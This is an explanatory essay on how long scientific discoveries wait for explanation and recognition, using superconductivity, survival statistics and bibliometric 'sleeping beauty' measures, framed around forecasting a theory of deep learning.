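# How long discoveries wait for recognition and explanation, and what this implies for deep learning

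## Which intervals the studies measure

Scientific discoveries often go unnoticed, unexplained or unrewarded for years. Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications and citations, have measured some of these waits, and historians and philosophers of science have measured others. Their results bear on how long it usually takes to understand a puzzle after it appears, which matters for artificial intelligence if making AI systems safe depends partly on understanding how they learn. Most current AI systems are deep neural networks, which are programs that acquire their abilities by training on large amounts of data. Engineers design the training process but do not choose what the network learns from it.

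In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They write that people neither understand how these systems work nor reliably control them, and they think it unclear whether current methods for studying those mechanisms can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they list ten open questions that they expect a theory of learning to be able to solve in the next decade. To sceptics who ask why no such theory exists yet, they reply that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. The ten-year expectation and the comparison with other sciences are both claims about waiting times, and checking either one requires settling which wait it refers to and which past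 cases count.

### Four lags on one timeline

Superconductivity is a convenient first case because its main dates are clear. On 8 April 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his staff in Leiden cooled a mercury wire with liquid helium and saw its electrical resistance vanish at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. They ruled out a short circuit, but according to *The Discovery of Superconductivity* (van Delft and Kes, 2011), a satisfactory fundamental explanation came only in 1957, with the BCS theory, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer. In Nobel Prize Outreach's short summary, *John Bardeen*, the electrons in a very cold metal form pairs through their interaction with the atoms of the crystal, their movement becomes orderly, and the resistance disappears.

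The **explanation lag** is the time from the first report of a surprising phenomenon to the first substantially correct account of it. For superconductivity, it is 46 years. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) gives the same figure and dates the observations and explanations behind Nobel Prizes in physics.

The length of the lag depends on what counts as "substantially correct". *Nobel Prize in Physics 1972* (Peter, 1972) lists several theories that preceded BCS, including the London theory of 1935 and the Landau-Ginzburg equations of 1950. These described how superconductors behave without deriving that behaviour from the electrons. Counting the London theory as the explanation gives a lag of 24 years. Bardeen would probably have objected, since Peter quotes him as still seeing "major unsettled questions" in 1956, though he thought the area in which the answers must lie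 had narrowed considerably. I would not call 24 years a mistake, however, because it may be the more useful number for an engineer who only needs to predict what a superconductor will do.

The other three lags start from a publication. The **recognition lag** runs from a paper's publication until other researchers cite it heavily, so it measures attention rather than belief. Gor'kov (2011), in *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union*, recalls that no one in Lev Landau's theory group in Moscow, where he was a junior scientist, had noticed Cooper's 1956 paper on electron pairs or the first short BCS letter. The group took notice of Cooper's result in the autumn of 1957, when the mathematician and physicist Nikolai Bogolyubov presented his own version of the theory, faced heated questions, and repeated Cooper's calculation on the blackboard. The delay for this one group was about a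 year. Measuring the delay for a whole field requires yearly citation counts.

The **acceptance lag** runs from the publication of an explanation to its adoption by most researchers in the field. Accounts of this lag differ for BCS. Gor'kov writes that Soviet theorists recognised the theory at once, "unlike in the West". He attributes this to Landau's earlier work on liquid helium, which had led them to expect a gap in the energy spectrum of the electrons, and BCS derived one. *Slippery Wave Functions V2.01* (2013) reports that theorists elsewhere argued BCS had to be wrong because it lacked gauge invariance, a basic symmetry of quantum physics that requires certain changes in the mathematical description to leave the physical system unchanged. Philip Anderson showed soon afterwards how the theory does respect this symmetry. The American Physical Society (APS) describes the theory as "quickly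 accepted as correct". These accounts are compatible if the dispute was short, but they give no single date of acceptance, because the date depends on whose agreement one requires and how much of it.

Finally, the **prize lag** is the time from a discovery to the Nobel Prize awarded for it. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) dates each discovery by the publication of the prize-winning work. By that rule, the lag for Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer is 15 years, from their 1957 theory of superconductivity to their 1972 prize. Measured from the discovery of superconductivity in 1911, it would be 61 years. Argonne National Laboratory's *10 things you may not know about superconductivity* counts Kamerlingh Onnes's 1913 prize among the prizes for superconductivity research, although it was awarded for his work on matter at low temperature. Treating that as the prize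 for superconductivity would give a lag of two years.

| Date | Event | What it means for the lags |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory observes superconductivity in mercury | Explanation lag starts |
| 1957 | Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer publish their theory | Explanation lag ends at 46 years; recognition, acceptance and prize lags for the theory start |
| The year in which citations climb | Other researchers cite the theory heavily | Recognition lag ends |
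| 1957 for Soviet theorists, somewhat later for the critics | Physicists adopt the theory | Acceptance lag ends, at a date that varies by community |
| 1972 | The three theorists receive the Nobel Prize | Prize lag ends at 15 years |

Recognition, acceptance and prize lags all cover some of the same years after 1957, so adding them together would count those years more than once. The events also don't have to happen in the order shown in the table. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductors that work at much higher temperatures than the metals BCS had explained, and they received the Nobel Prize the next year. Schindler notes that the explanation physicists had at the time no longer looks fully adequate, so the explanation lag has not ended.

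The explanation lag is the most relevant to the safety question. The acceptance lag also matters, because a regulator or engineer who has to rely on an explanation will usually want to know that most specialists believe it. The recognition and prize lags are less directly relevant, because a paper can collect citations for a finding that nobody understands, and a prize committee can wait decades after everyone understands it.

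### Medians, means and unfinished waits

After choosing which interval to measure, researchers still have to choose how to summarise the measurements. If nine hypothetical puzzles took 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 48 years to explain, the **median** is the middle value, 3 years, and the **mean** is the total, 90 years, divided by nine, or 10 years. Seven of the nine puzzles took less time than the mean. If the slowest had taken 98 years instead of 48, the mean would have risen to almost 16 years, but the median would still have been 3.

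A writer who reports that explanations "typically take three years" and one who reports that they "take ten years on average" may be looking at the same list, with the first using the median and the second the mean. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a primer for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note that waiting times of this kind usually include many early events and a few very late ones, so statisticians seldom use the mean. But the median hides how long the longest waits are, and someone planning around one important puzzle may care a great deal about the chance of a 48-year wait.

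A **survival curve**, which plots the share of cases still waiting after a given time, keeps more of the information. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often death, but here a puzzle "survives" until it is explained. In the invented set, seven of the nine puzzles (78%) are still open after one year, 56% after two, 44% after three, and 22% after eight. Only one puzzle (11%) is open from year 20 until year 48. The median is the time at which the curve crosses one half, here year 3.

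Real records are rarely complete, because some puzzles are still unsolved when the historian stops counting. Suppose that all nine puzzles appeared in the same year and that two are still unsolved when she stops ten years later. She knows seven waiting times exactly, but knows only that the other two exceed ten years. This is called **right-censoring**, which means that a case is still unresolved when the data end, so only a minimum waiting time is known.

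Censored cases are easy to mishandle. If the historian drops the two open puzzles, the mean of the remaining seven is about 3 years. If she enters them as though they had ended at ten years, the mean is just under 5. The true mean, which she cannot yet know, is 10. Her median is still accurate if she keeps the open cases in the list, because she knows both belong at the long end and the middle value remains 3. Statisticians have methods for estimating waiting times from censored data that treat the time elapsed in each open case as a minimum.

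High-temperature superconductivity is a real example of a discovery still waiting for an explanation. Its minimum explanation lag was 25 years in 2011, when van Delft and Kes wrote that many deep questions about these materials remained unanswered, and it had grown to 39 years by the time of Schindler's 2025 paper. Excluding the case from a data set because it has no end date would remove one of the longest waits in the field.

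The **hazard rate** is the chance per year that an open case is resolved. It equals the number of resolutions in a period divided by the total years that open cases spent waiting in that period. During the first three years, the invented puzzles accumulate 21 puzzle-years of waiting (nine in the first year, seven in the second, five in the third) and five of them are explained, so the hazard is about 24% a year. From the ninth year onward, the last two puzzles accumulate 52 puzzle-years, and the hazard is about 4% a year.

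A mixed set of easy and hard puzzles produces this fall even if no puzzle becomes harder with age, because researchers solve the easy ones first and the hard ones remain. Either way, a new puzzle drawn from this set waits 10 years on average, while one that has already gone 8 years without an explanation waits another 26 on average, so a forecaster can't take a long wait as a sign that an explanation is near.

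If the hazard stayed constant, a puzzle's age would not affect how much longer it was likely to wait. As Clark and colleagues explain, a constant hazard corresponds to an exponential distribution of waiting times. The share still waiting after *t* years is then S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard, and this share halves at equal intervals. With a median of 3 years, it would halve sixteen times by year 48, leaving about one puzzle in 65,000 still waiting, compared with one in nine in the invented set.

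A distribution has a **heavy tail** when very long waits are far more common than in an exponential distribution. For example, the share still waiting after a long time t might fall in proportion to 1/t. Half of the puzzles open at year 10 would then still be open at year 20, and half of those at year 40, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The mean of such a distribution is infinite, and the average of any sample depends mostly on its few longest cases. Nine cases cannot establish this pattern, because telling a heavy tail from a single unusually long wait takes many observations of long waits, which are also the observations most likely to be censored.

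### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster who uses past waits has to decide which ones are relevant. Those cases form the **reference class**. The **base rate** is the frequency or waiting time in that class. The forecaster starts from it, then adjusts for anything special about the new case.

People often do this informally. *myPhysmatics* (2025) repeats a remark by a physicist named Greene, apparently made when high-temperature superconductivity was about twenty years old. She was not worried that it remained unsolved, because "some very smart people" had needed almost 50 years to get from the discovery of superconductivity to BCS. Her comparison is sensible, since the two problems are close in subject and difficulty, but a single case cannot show how much waiting times vary, and in superconductivity they vary enormously. Van Delft and Kes mention magnesium diboride, a simple metal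 that superconducts at the surprisingly high temperature of about 40 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists explained it with an extended version of BCS within a year of that discovery.

In superconductivity alone, the waits for an explanation have been under one year, 46 years, and 39 years so far. The obvious difference is that a suitable theory already existed in the shortest case. A forecaster who knew whether existing theory covered a new superconductor could use a narrower reference class and estimate the wait much more accurately. But when a surprising result first appears, it is often unclear whether existing theory covers it, and finding out may be most of the work of explaining it.

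The two remarks by Simon and colleagues involve the same choice. "Several decades" is a base rate for the growth of whole sciences, but their ten open questions are narrower. They include why some training methods work better than others and whether theory can predict how fast a network's performance improves with size. A reference class of single puzzling phenomena would suit such questions better, and it could have a much shorter median wait, with a long tail.

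## How delayed recognition is measured from citations

The recognition lag is the easiest of the four lags to measure on a large scale, because citation databases record which papers cite which, year by year, for tens of millions of papers. Explanation lags are harder to measure because historians have to reconstruct them one case at a time. Most papers collect citations fastest in the first few years after publication and more slowly after that. Bibliometricians speak of delayed recognition when a paper gets few citations for years and then many. They have disagreed about how few citations count as neglect, how long the neglect must last and how many later citations count as recognition, and the number of delayed papers they find depends heavily on these thresholds.

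### Case histories and thresholds

Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, asked readers of his magazine *Current Contents* for examples of neglected work and then looked up the citations. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Garfield, 1990) discusses inhibin, a hormone from the testes and ovaries. J. C. Mottram and W. Cramer published the idea in 1923, and D. Roy McCullagh named the hormone in 1932. Citations to McCullagh's paper rose from the mid-1970s, when research on inhibin revived, but citations to Mottram and Cramer's paper barely changed. Garfield concluded that only McCullagh's paper looked like a case of delayed recognition, but his data began in 1945, so he could not tell how often either paper had been cited before then.

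Another reader proposed a 1963 paper by Arvid Carlsson and Margit Lindqvist on how the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine acts in the brain. Its citations peaked 14 years after publication. But by 1970 it was already receiving more than 20 a year, so Garfield doubted that the field had overlooked it.

To get beyond anecdotes, Garfield counted a paper as a case of delayed recognition if it had at most 10 citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. He applied this rule by hand to the 750 most-cited papers in his index, each with more than 1,300 citations, and found about 20 that fit. The search could therefore find only neglected papers that later became very highly cited, and it missed any whose citations took 25 years to rise. But ten citations a year is a generous definition of neglect. Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts averaged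 8 a year for its first decade and reached 134 in 1967. Garfield also did not hold strictly to his limit, since one of the possible cases he discusses had 11 citations at age 10.

Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better Late Than Never?*, followed all of the almost 450,000 papers in the 1980 volume of the index to 2000. They treated a paper as neglected if it had no more than one citation in its first three years or, under a stricter condition, no more than two in its first five. They allowed one or two because authors often cite themselves. They counted a neglected paper as a case of delayed recognition if it then collected at least 100 citations by 2000. They found 77 cases with the three-year condition and 29 with the five-year condition.

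They then noticed that in some journals an average paper collected about 100 citations over the same period, so reaching 100 there was not unusual. Their revised rule required at least 50 citations and at least ten times the journal's average, which reduced the counts to 60 and 16. This made it easier for papers in little-cited journals to qualify. A German-language urology paper qualified with 87 citations because its journal's average was about 3.5. In the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, where the average was about 64, a paper needed almost 640.

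The three-year condition also allows some very short delays. One medical paper on the study's list received its first citation in 1983, had 19 by the end of 1984, and attracted none after 1991. Few people would call that a neglected discovery. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004), a short summary of the study, gives a different definition, in which the period of neglect is five years and a paper needs either 50 citations or ten times the journal's figure. It still gives the count as 60, which the original study obtained by using three years and requiring both citation conditions.

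Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave delayed papers the name that stuck. A **sleeping beauty** is a paper with few citations for years and then a sudden rise. He described each one by three measurements:

- The **length of sleep** is the duration of the neglect, which he set at between five and ten years from publication.
- The **depth of sleep** is the average number of citations a year during that time. He called up to one a year "deep" and between one and two "less deep".
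- The **awake intensity** is the citation rate over the next four years, and his lowest class began at 21 citations in total.

Van Raan left out self-citations and adjusted his counts for the growing number of papers that could cite or receive citations. The most extreme case he found was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a branch of theoretical physics, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. He excluded papers that attracted a fair number of citations early and far more later, because he regarded them as ordinary classics. He also excluded papers whose citations rose too slowly to reach 21 in the four years after their sleep.

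Small changes in these settings have large effects. Among papers from 1988 that slept for ten years, 41 in deep sleep and 276 in less deep sleep received 21 to 30 citations in the next four years. Van Raan later made the length of the awake period adjustable as well, in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). He found 389 physics papers that averaged no more than one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Lowering the maximum during sleep to one citation every two years left 125 papers, and allowing none left 3. When he kept the original maximum but required ten citations a year after the sleep, 41 of the 389 remained.

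Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, needed no fixed period of sleep. Working with the *Physical Review* family of journals, he looked for what he called revived classics. These were papers, other than reviews, that met three criteria:

- They appeared before 1961.
- They had more than 250 citations from *Physical Review* journals.
- The average age of those citations was more than 0.7 of the age of the paper.

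A citation's age is the number of years between the cited paper and the citing one. If a paper receives the same number of citations every year, the ratio of their average age to the paper's age is one-half. If its yearly citations grow in a straight line from zero, the ratio is two-thirds, slightly below Redner's minimum of 0.7. Twelve papers met his criteria, including the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete. It received 36 citations before 1980 and 456 from then until June 2003, and its ratio was almost 0.9. Redner's definition, which he described as arbitrary, excludes every paper from 1961 onward and every neglected paper that later had only moderate success.

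The rules can give different results for the same paper. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) tests Garfield's 1980 essay, *Premature Discovery or Delayed Recognition*. By 1990 the essay had 21 citations, 16 of them from Garfield. Mir and Ausloos conclude that it fails his rule, but they read his limit of ten citations as a total for the first decade, whereas his fuller statement of the rule sets it at ten a year. Without self-citations, the essay had 10 citations in 25 years and then 20 in the four years from 2007 to 2010, so they classify it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria. That rate of five a year just meets the lowest rate in van Raan's 2015 study, but the total falls one citation short of the lowest class in his 2004 study.

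### The beauty coefficient

*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure without thresholds, the **beauty coefficient** (B). It gives every paper a score, which is higher the longer the paper goes with few citations and the higher its citations later peak.

The calculation starts from a graph of a paper's citations in each year. Let cₜ be the number of citations in year t after publication, with year 0 the year of publication itself. The paper has its highest yearly count, cₘ, in year tₘ. A straight reference line runs from the point for year 0 to the peak, and its height in year t is

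ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / tₘ

The line represents a paper whose citations grow by the same amount every year until they peak. For each year up to the peak, Ke and colleagues take the gap between the line and the actual count, divide it by the actual count (or by 1 if the paper had no citations that year), and add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ

B is 0 for a paper whose citations follow the line exactly or peak in the year of publication. A paper whose citations rise quickly and then level off lies above the line and gets a negative score. Years far below the line contribute most, particularly those with no citations or only one. The division penalizes early citations by shrinking the contribution of any year in which the paper had two or more.

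Suppose a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The reference line rises by 2 citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 in year 9, then 0 in year 10. The divisor is 1 in years 0 to 9, so B is the sum of the gaps, which is 90.

If the paper instead gets 5 citations a year in years 1 to 9 and its peak stays the same, the gaps in those years run from −3 to 13 in steps of 2 and add up to 45. Dividing each gap by that year's 5 citations and adding the results gives B = 9. This is a tenth of the earlier score, because the early citations halve the total gap and the penalty then divides it by five.

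The table adds two intermediate cases and compares them with the older definitions of neglect. Each of the four papers has no citations in year 0 and 20 in year 10.

| Citations a year in years 1 to 9 | B | Depth of a ten-year sleep for van Raan | Neglected for Glänzel and colleagues (three-year condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | Deep | Yes |
| 1 | 81 | Deep | No |
| 2 | 36 | Less deep | No |
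| 5 | 9 | Too many citations to qualify | No |

One citation a year lowers the score only slightly, because the divisor is still 1, but a second citation each year more than halves it. A score of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1% of the 22 million that Ke and colleagues scored from the Web of Science, a database covering most fields of research.

B combines the length of the wait with the height of the citation peak, so papers with different waits can have the same score. If a paper has no citations before its peak year, the formula reduces to cₘ × (tₘ − 1) / 2. A paper that peaks at 10 citations in year 19 therefore has B = 90, the same as the paper in the example, although it waited almost twice as long.

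To date the end of the neglect, Ke and colleagues use the **awakening time**, which is the year up to the peak in which the citation curve lies farthest from the reference line. They measure the distance at right angles to the line:

dₜ = |(cₘ − c₀) × t − tₘ × cₜ + tₘ × c₀| / √((cₘ − c₀)² + tₘ²)

The denominator is the same for every year of a given paper, so the maximum falls in the year with the largest numerator. In the first example, the numerator equals 20t through year 9 and drops to zero in year 10, so the awakening time is year 9. It is also year 9 for the other three papers in the table. The awakening time is this method's closest measure of the recognition lag. For the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper, it falls in 1994, 59 years after publication.

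### What distorts the score

The growth of science alone can make a paper look neglected. Redner found that after the Second World War the yearly number of *Physical Review* articles doubled about every 15 years. If a paper receives one citation in its first year and keeps the same share of attention as the literature grows, its yearly citations also double every 15 years, reaching eight a year after 45 years. Its citation curve bends upward and lies below the reference line throughout, so its B is about 19, twice the score of the paper with five early citations a year, even though its share of attention never changed. Dividing each year's citations by the number of papers published that year would remove this effect, but the formula for B uses raw counts.

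Differences between fields cause a similar problem. Peaks tend to be higher in fields where authors cite more papers, and doubling the peak of a paper with no early citations doubles its B. First citations also come later in some fields. Glänzel and colleagues found that more than 80% of the biomedical papers that ever received a citation had one within three years, compared with 60% in mathematics. A fixed three-year window will therefore count a larger share of the mathematics papers as neglected. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing scores between disciplines or between papers of different ages may be problematic.

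A database can also create or hide a delay by omitting citations. A 1980 paper on statistical models for psychologists made Glänzel and colleagues' list because the Science Citation Index did not cover most of the journals that cited it. Social scientists had been citing it frequently since 1981. The opposite happened to a 1939 paper by A. L. Patterson on measuring the size of small crystals with X-rays. It has the third-highest B in the Web of Science data, but it does not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues count only citations from the journals of the American Physical Society, where it appeared. Most of its later citations probably came from other journals.

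Scores also change as new citations arrive. Suppose the first paper in the table keeps receiving 20 citations a year until year 19, then receives 100 in year 20. The new peak makes the reference line much steeper, which raises B from 90 to about 251 and moves the awakening time from year 9 to year 19. The measured recognition lag more than doubles, even though the citations in the first decade are unchanged. For papers with several citation peaks, the scores also depend on where the calculation stops. According to *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026), Garfield's 1980 essay has a B of 159.55 for its 2018 peak and 144.62 for its 2023 peak.

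This is another form of right-censoring, because a paper's yearly citations may peak after the database ends. In the Web of Science data, which ended in 2011, about 14% of the papers with a positive B had not yet fallen to half of their highest yearly count. Around 60% of those reached their highest count in the final year. Ke and colleagues report that leaving out papers that have not yet declined hardly changes the overall distribution of scores. Later peaks therefore matter little in a survey of millions of papers, but they can still mislead anyone trying to date the recognition of one recent paper.

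### Later indices

B is calculated only from citations up to a paper's highest peak. If that peak comes in the first year or two, the paper scores close to zero, even if researchers forget it for decades and then return to it. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, address this by splitting each citation history into two halves and finding the highest peak in each. They draw a line to each peak from a zero point one year after publication and measure the line's angle above the time axis. The tangent of this **citation angle** is the height of the peak divided by the number of years it took to reach. An early angle above 60° suggests immediate recognition and a late angle above 5° suggests possible delay, though a paper can have both.

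The two angles describe a revived paper better than a single score does, but the late angle is a poor measure of delay. A peak of 20 citations after 20 years gives an angle of 45°, and the same peak after 40 years gives about 27°, so a longer wait produces a lower value. Ye and Bornmann also have to reintroduce thresholds. In their scheme, a typical sleeping beauty must have more than 20 citations in the four years up to its late peak, no more than two a year on average while it sleeps, and at least ten years between its early and late peaks. Of 166,870 natural science articles from 1980, about a quarter had a late angle above 5°, but only 126 also met the other conditions.

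Another approach uses the timing of citations and ignores the height of the peak. Ye and Bornmann describe a 2010 method by Rodrigo Costas and colleagues that finds the year in which a paper reaches half of its total citations. Recognition counts as delayed if that year falls beyond an upper-quartile limit. The method can classify papers with modest citation totals, which Garfield's and Redner's rules exclude. But the halfway year moves later as long as the paper keeps being cited.

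*Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Yadav, Scholz and Pervin, 2023) criticises existing methods for arbitrary thresholds and inconsistent values, and proposes a new coefficient. The paper reports that initial results suggest the coefficient performs better than the others. Such claims are difficult to check because there is no independent list of neglected papers. Ke and colleagues tested B against Redner's twelve revived classics and found six of them in their own top ten for physics. The agreement is good, but Redner's list was chosen by citation thresholds, so it is not an independent check.

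### Citations and understanding

These indices are all based on citation counts, and a citation can credit an explanation, borrow a technique or dispute a result. Researchers can also know about a paper without citing it. Thomas Anderson's 1951 paper on preserving the three-dimensional structure of specimens for the electron microscope took 19 years to exceed ten citations in a year. Yet Anderson recalled, in a passage quoted by Garfield, that everyone knew about the method from the pictures he showed at meetings. Few microscopists adopted it until scanning electron microscopes became practical.

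Citations can also fall while understanding stays the same. According to Redner, the 1957 BCS paper on superconductivity received its fewest citations in 1985, the year before high-temperature superconductors were discovered. Physicists could still explain ordinary superconductors in 1985, but fewer of them were working on the subject. In a reply to readers, *Weighing the Value of Physical Review Citation Statistics* (Redner, 2005), he adds that the most important advances eventually become so familiar that nobody cites the original work.

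When a delayed paper offers an explanation, its citations don't show whether the explanation is right. In 1980 T. Ogino and M. Aoki published a study of why the semiconductor gallium nitride gives off yellow light. The paper had only two citations by 1992 but later collected 20 to 30 a year, as gallium nitride became a popular subject. Glänzel and colleagues describe it as the first in-depth study "trying to explain" the mechanism. A year later, Glänzel and Garfield wrote that it had "explained" the mechanism. The citation record is the same whether the explanation lag for yellow luminescence ended in 1980, as the second description implies, or continued for years, as the first allows.

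## How common delayed recognition is and what ends it

In 2004, Glänzel and Garfield called delayed recognition a myth because they had found only 60 cases among 450,000 papers. In 2015, Ke and colleagues calculated the beauty coefficient of more than 22 million papers and described sleeping beauties as "far from exceptional". The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions, because most of the disagreement is about what counts as delayed recognition.

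### The distribution of B

Ke and colleagues used two datasets. One contained 384,649 physics papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, for which they counted only citations from those journals. The other contained 22,379,244 natural and social science papers from the Web of Science, published between 1900 and 2011. They left out papers that had never been cited, which removed more than a third of the Web of Science papers.

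Ke and colleagues found that most papers have low scores and that the number of papers falls steadily as the score rises. They found no separate cluster of high scores, which we would expect if neglected papers were a distinct kind. For physics papers with B above 22.27, the decline fits a **power law** with an exponent of 2.35. In a power law, multiplying the score by a given factor always divides the number of papers by the same amount. The number of papers falls similarly in the Web of Science data. About 224,000 papers score at least 33.21, but only 1,000 score at least 317.93 and only 15 score at least 2,184.

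The table shows six of those 15 papers.

| Paper | B | Published | Awakening year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 11,600 | 1906 | 2002 | 96 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 10,769 | 1958 | 2007 | 49 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 3,978 | 1901 | 2002 | 101 |
| Wilson, on statistical inference | 2,736 | 1927 | 1999 | 72 |
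| Møller and Plesset, on systems of many electrons | 2,584 | 1934 | 1982 | 48 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 2,258 | 1935 | 1994 | 59 |

Some late surges in citations might be luck. Burrell (2005) noted in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that much theoretical work treats citation as a random process, in which a paper could wake by chance. Ke and colleagues therefore compared the physics data with two **null models**, which simulate the citation record that a simple random process alone would produce.

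In the first model, a computer repeatedly picks two citations at random and swaps the papers they point to, unless the swap would make a paper cite one from a later year. This randomizes the timing of each paper's citations without changing their total number. The highest B after this reshuffling was 30, whereas Clarence Zener's 1951 paper on manganese compounds scores 1,722 in the real data. Random timing rarely produces a late surge because the number of papers available to cite grows each year, so an old paper becomes less likely to receive any given citation.

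The second model rebuilds the literature year by year, with as many new papers and references as in the real record. The probability that a new paper cites an older one is proportional to one plus the citations the older paper already has. Popular papers become more popular, and some citation counts rise slowly for decades. The range of B is still much smaller than in the real record.

These comparisons make luck an unlikely explanation for the extreme cases. But neither model accounts for renewed interest in a whole subject, which seems to happen often. The highest-scoring physics papers fall into a few topics, and papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories, so several awakenings may be a single revival of interest counted several times.

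*Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (Miura, Asatani and Sakata, 2021) compares 73 million papers from the Scopus database with a null model in which researchers recognise each paper's eventual importance as soon as it appears. For most papers, the simulated and real distributions of B were almost the same, and the real one differed mainly in having more very high scores. Both fitted a log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster than a power law, so the exact shape of the tail remains uncertain.

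### Why the studies disagree about rarity

Sleeping beauties can be uncommon even if their distribution is continuous. Van Raan had already described the distribution as continuous in 2004. He estimated that looser criteria would yield between 100 and 1,000 milder cases a year, which he considered "still not much" among about a million papers.

The table compares the counts. It includes a later study of medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019), which counted papers cited no more than once a year for five years and then at least five times a year for the next five.

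| Study and definition | Cases | Cases per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues, five years of neglect | 16 of about 450,000 | 0.4 |
| Glänzel and colleagues, three years of neglect | 60 of about 450,000 | 1.3 |
| Van Raan, ten years of deep sleep | 48 of about 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Van Raan, ten years of deep or less deep sleep | 359 of about 1,000,000 | 3.6 |
| Van Raan and Winnink, five years of deep sleep, medicine only | 5,247 of about 6.8 million | 7.7 |
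| Miura and colleagues, the top 1% by B among the 5% most cited for their field and year | 36,847 of about 73 million | 5, fixed in advance |

All these figures are below one in a thousand. The last one is fixed by its definition, since the top 1% of the top 5% is always 5 papers in 10,000, whatever the citation records look like. *Delayed Recognition*, a study of pairs of papers that are cited together, points out that users of B still have to choose the score at which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty. B can therefore rank papers by delay, but it cannot show how many are delayed.

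A low cut-off also admits papers that few people would call neglected discoveries. A paper with no citations until it receives seven in year 11 has a B of 35, which is enough for the top 1% of the Web of Science. Glänzel and colleagues required at least 50 citations.

Glänzel and Garfield also made a stronger claim, that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Testing it requires comparing delayed papers with other important papers rather than with all papers, because most papers never become important and including them makes any kind of success look rare. In *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, van Raan (2017) counted 1,021 physics, chemistry and engineering papers published between 1980 and 1994 that slept for ten years and then received at least 50 citations in the following ten. Another 77,420 papers from the same fields and years, about 76 for every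 sleeper, received at least 50 citations in the ten years immediately after publication.

This supports Glänzel and Garfield if heavy citation is a fair sign of significance. But it leaves out papers with shorter sleeps, and 1% of important papers could still include some very important ones. In *'Sleeping beauty' papers slumber for decades* (Cressey, 2015), the information scientist Dashun Wang says his model for predicting a paper's citations fails for about 6.5% of papers. He thinks sleeping beauties may be well within that 6.5%, though "not as rare as we had previously thought".

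### How the chance of awakening changes

From his 2004 counts, van Raan derived what he called the Grand Sleeping Beauty Equation:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

N is the number of sleeping beauties, s is the length of the sleep in years, c_s is the number of citations during the sleep, and c_w is the number in the four years after it. If the other quantities stay the same, there are about 15% as many papers when the sleep is twice as long, and about 1% as many when twice as many citations are required afterwards. Van Raan concluded that the probability of waking from a deep sleep falls as a power law with the length of the sleep, and that length matters less when the sleep is less deep.

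His data covered sleeps of only five to ten years, so they could not show whether the decline continues beyond that. Van Raan and Winnink later counted longer sleeps in medicine. The exponent for sleep length fell from about −1.7 for papers from the early 1980s to about −3.0 for those from 1998 to 2002. But they estimated the −3.0 from only two lengths, five and ten years, and a power law can fit any two points exactly.

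In their counts, the decline seems to slow for longer sleeps. Of the medical papers published from 1988 to 1992, 970 woke after five years, 100 after ten, 57 after 15 and 56 after 20. The number fell by about 90% between five and ten years, but by less than half between ten and 20. This may be partly because the literature has grown, which makes five citations a year easier to reach in later decades. Even so, it would be unwise to extend van Raan's equation to sleeps of 50 years.

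A rarely cited paper has a very low chance of waking at any age. Of about 4.3 million medical papers that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first five years, roughly one in a thousand woke in the next five, or about 0.02% a year. If that rate never declined, fewer than 3% of the papers would wake within a century.

First citations show a similar pattern. By Glänzel and colleagues' figures, papers from 1980 that were first cited six years after publication ended up with about 10% as many citations as those cited immediately, or 14% after adjusting for the shorter time they had left. Filippo Radicchi, one of the creators of B, told Cressey that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years to have none "forever".

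### What wakes a paper

Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least 75% of the citations came from journals outside the paper's own field. Papers with lower scores typically had a smaller share of outside citations.

One example is a 1977 paper by the anthropologist Wayne Zachary about conflict in a small group. Hardly anyone cited it for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used Zachary's data to test ways of finding communities in networks, and network scientists adopted the data as a standard benchmark. They were more interested in the record of who knew whom than in Zachary's explanation of why the group split.

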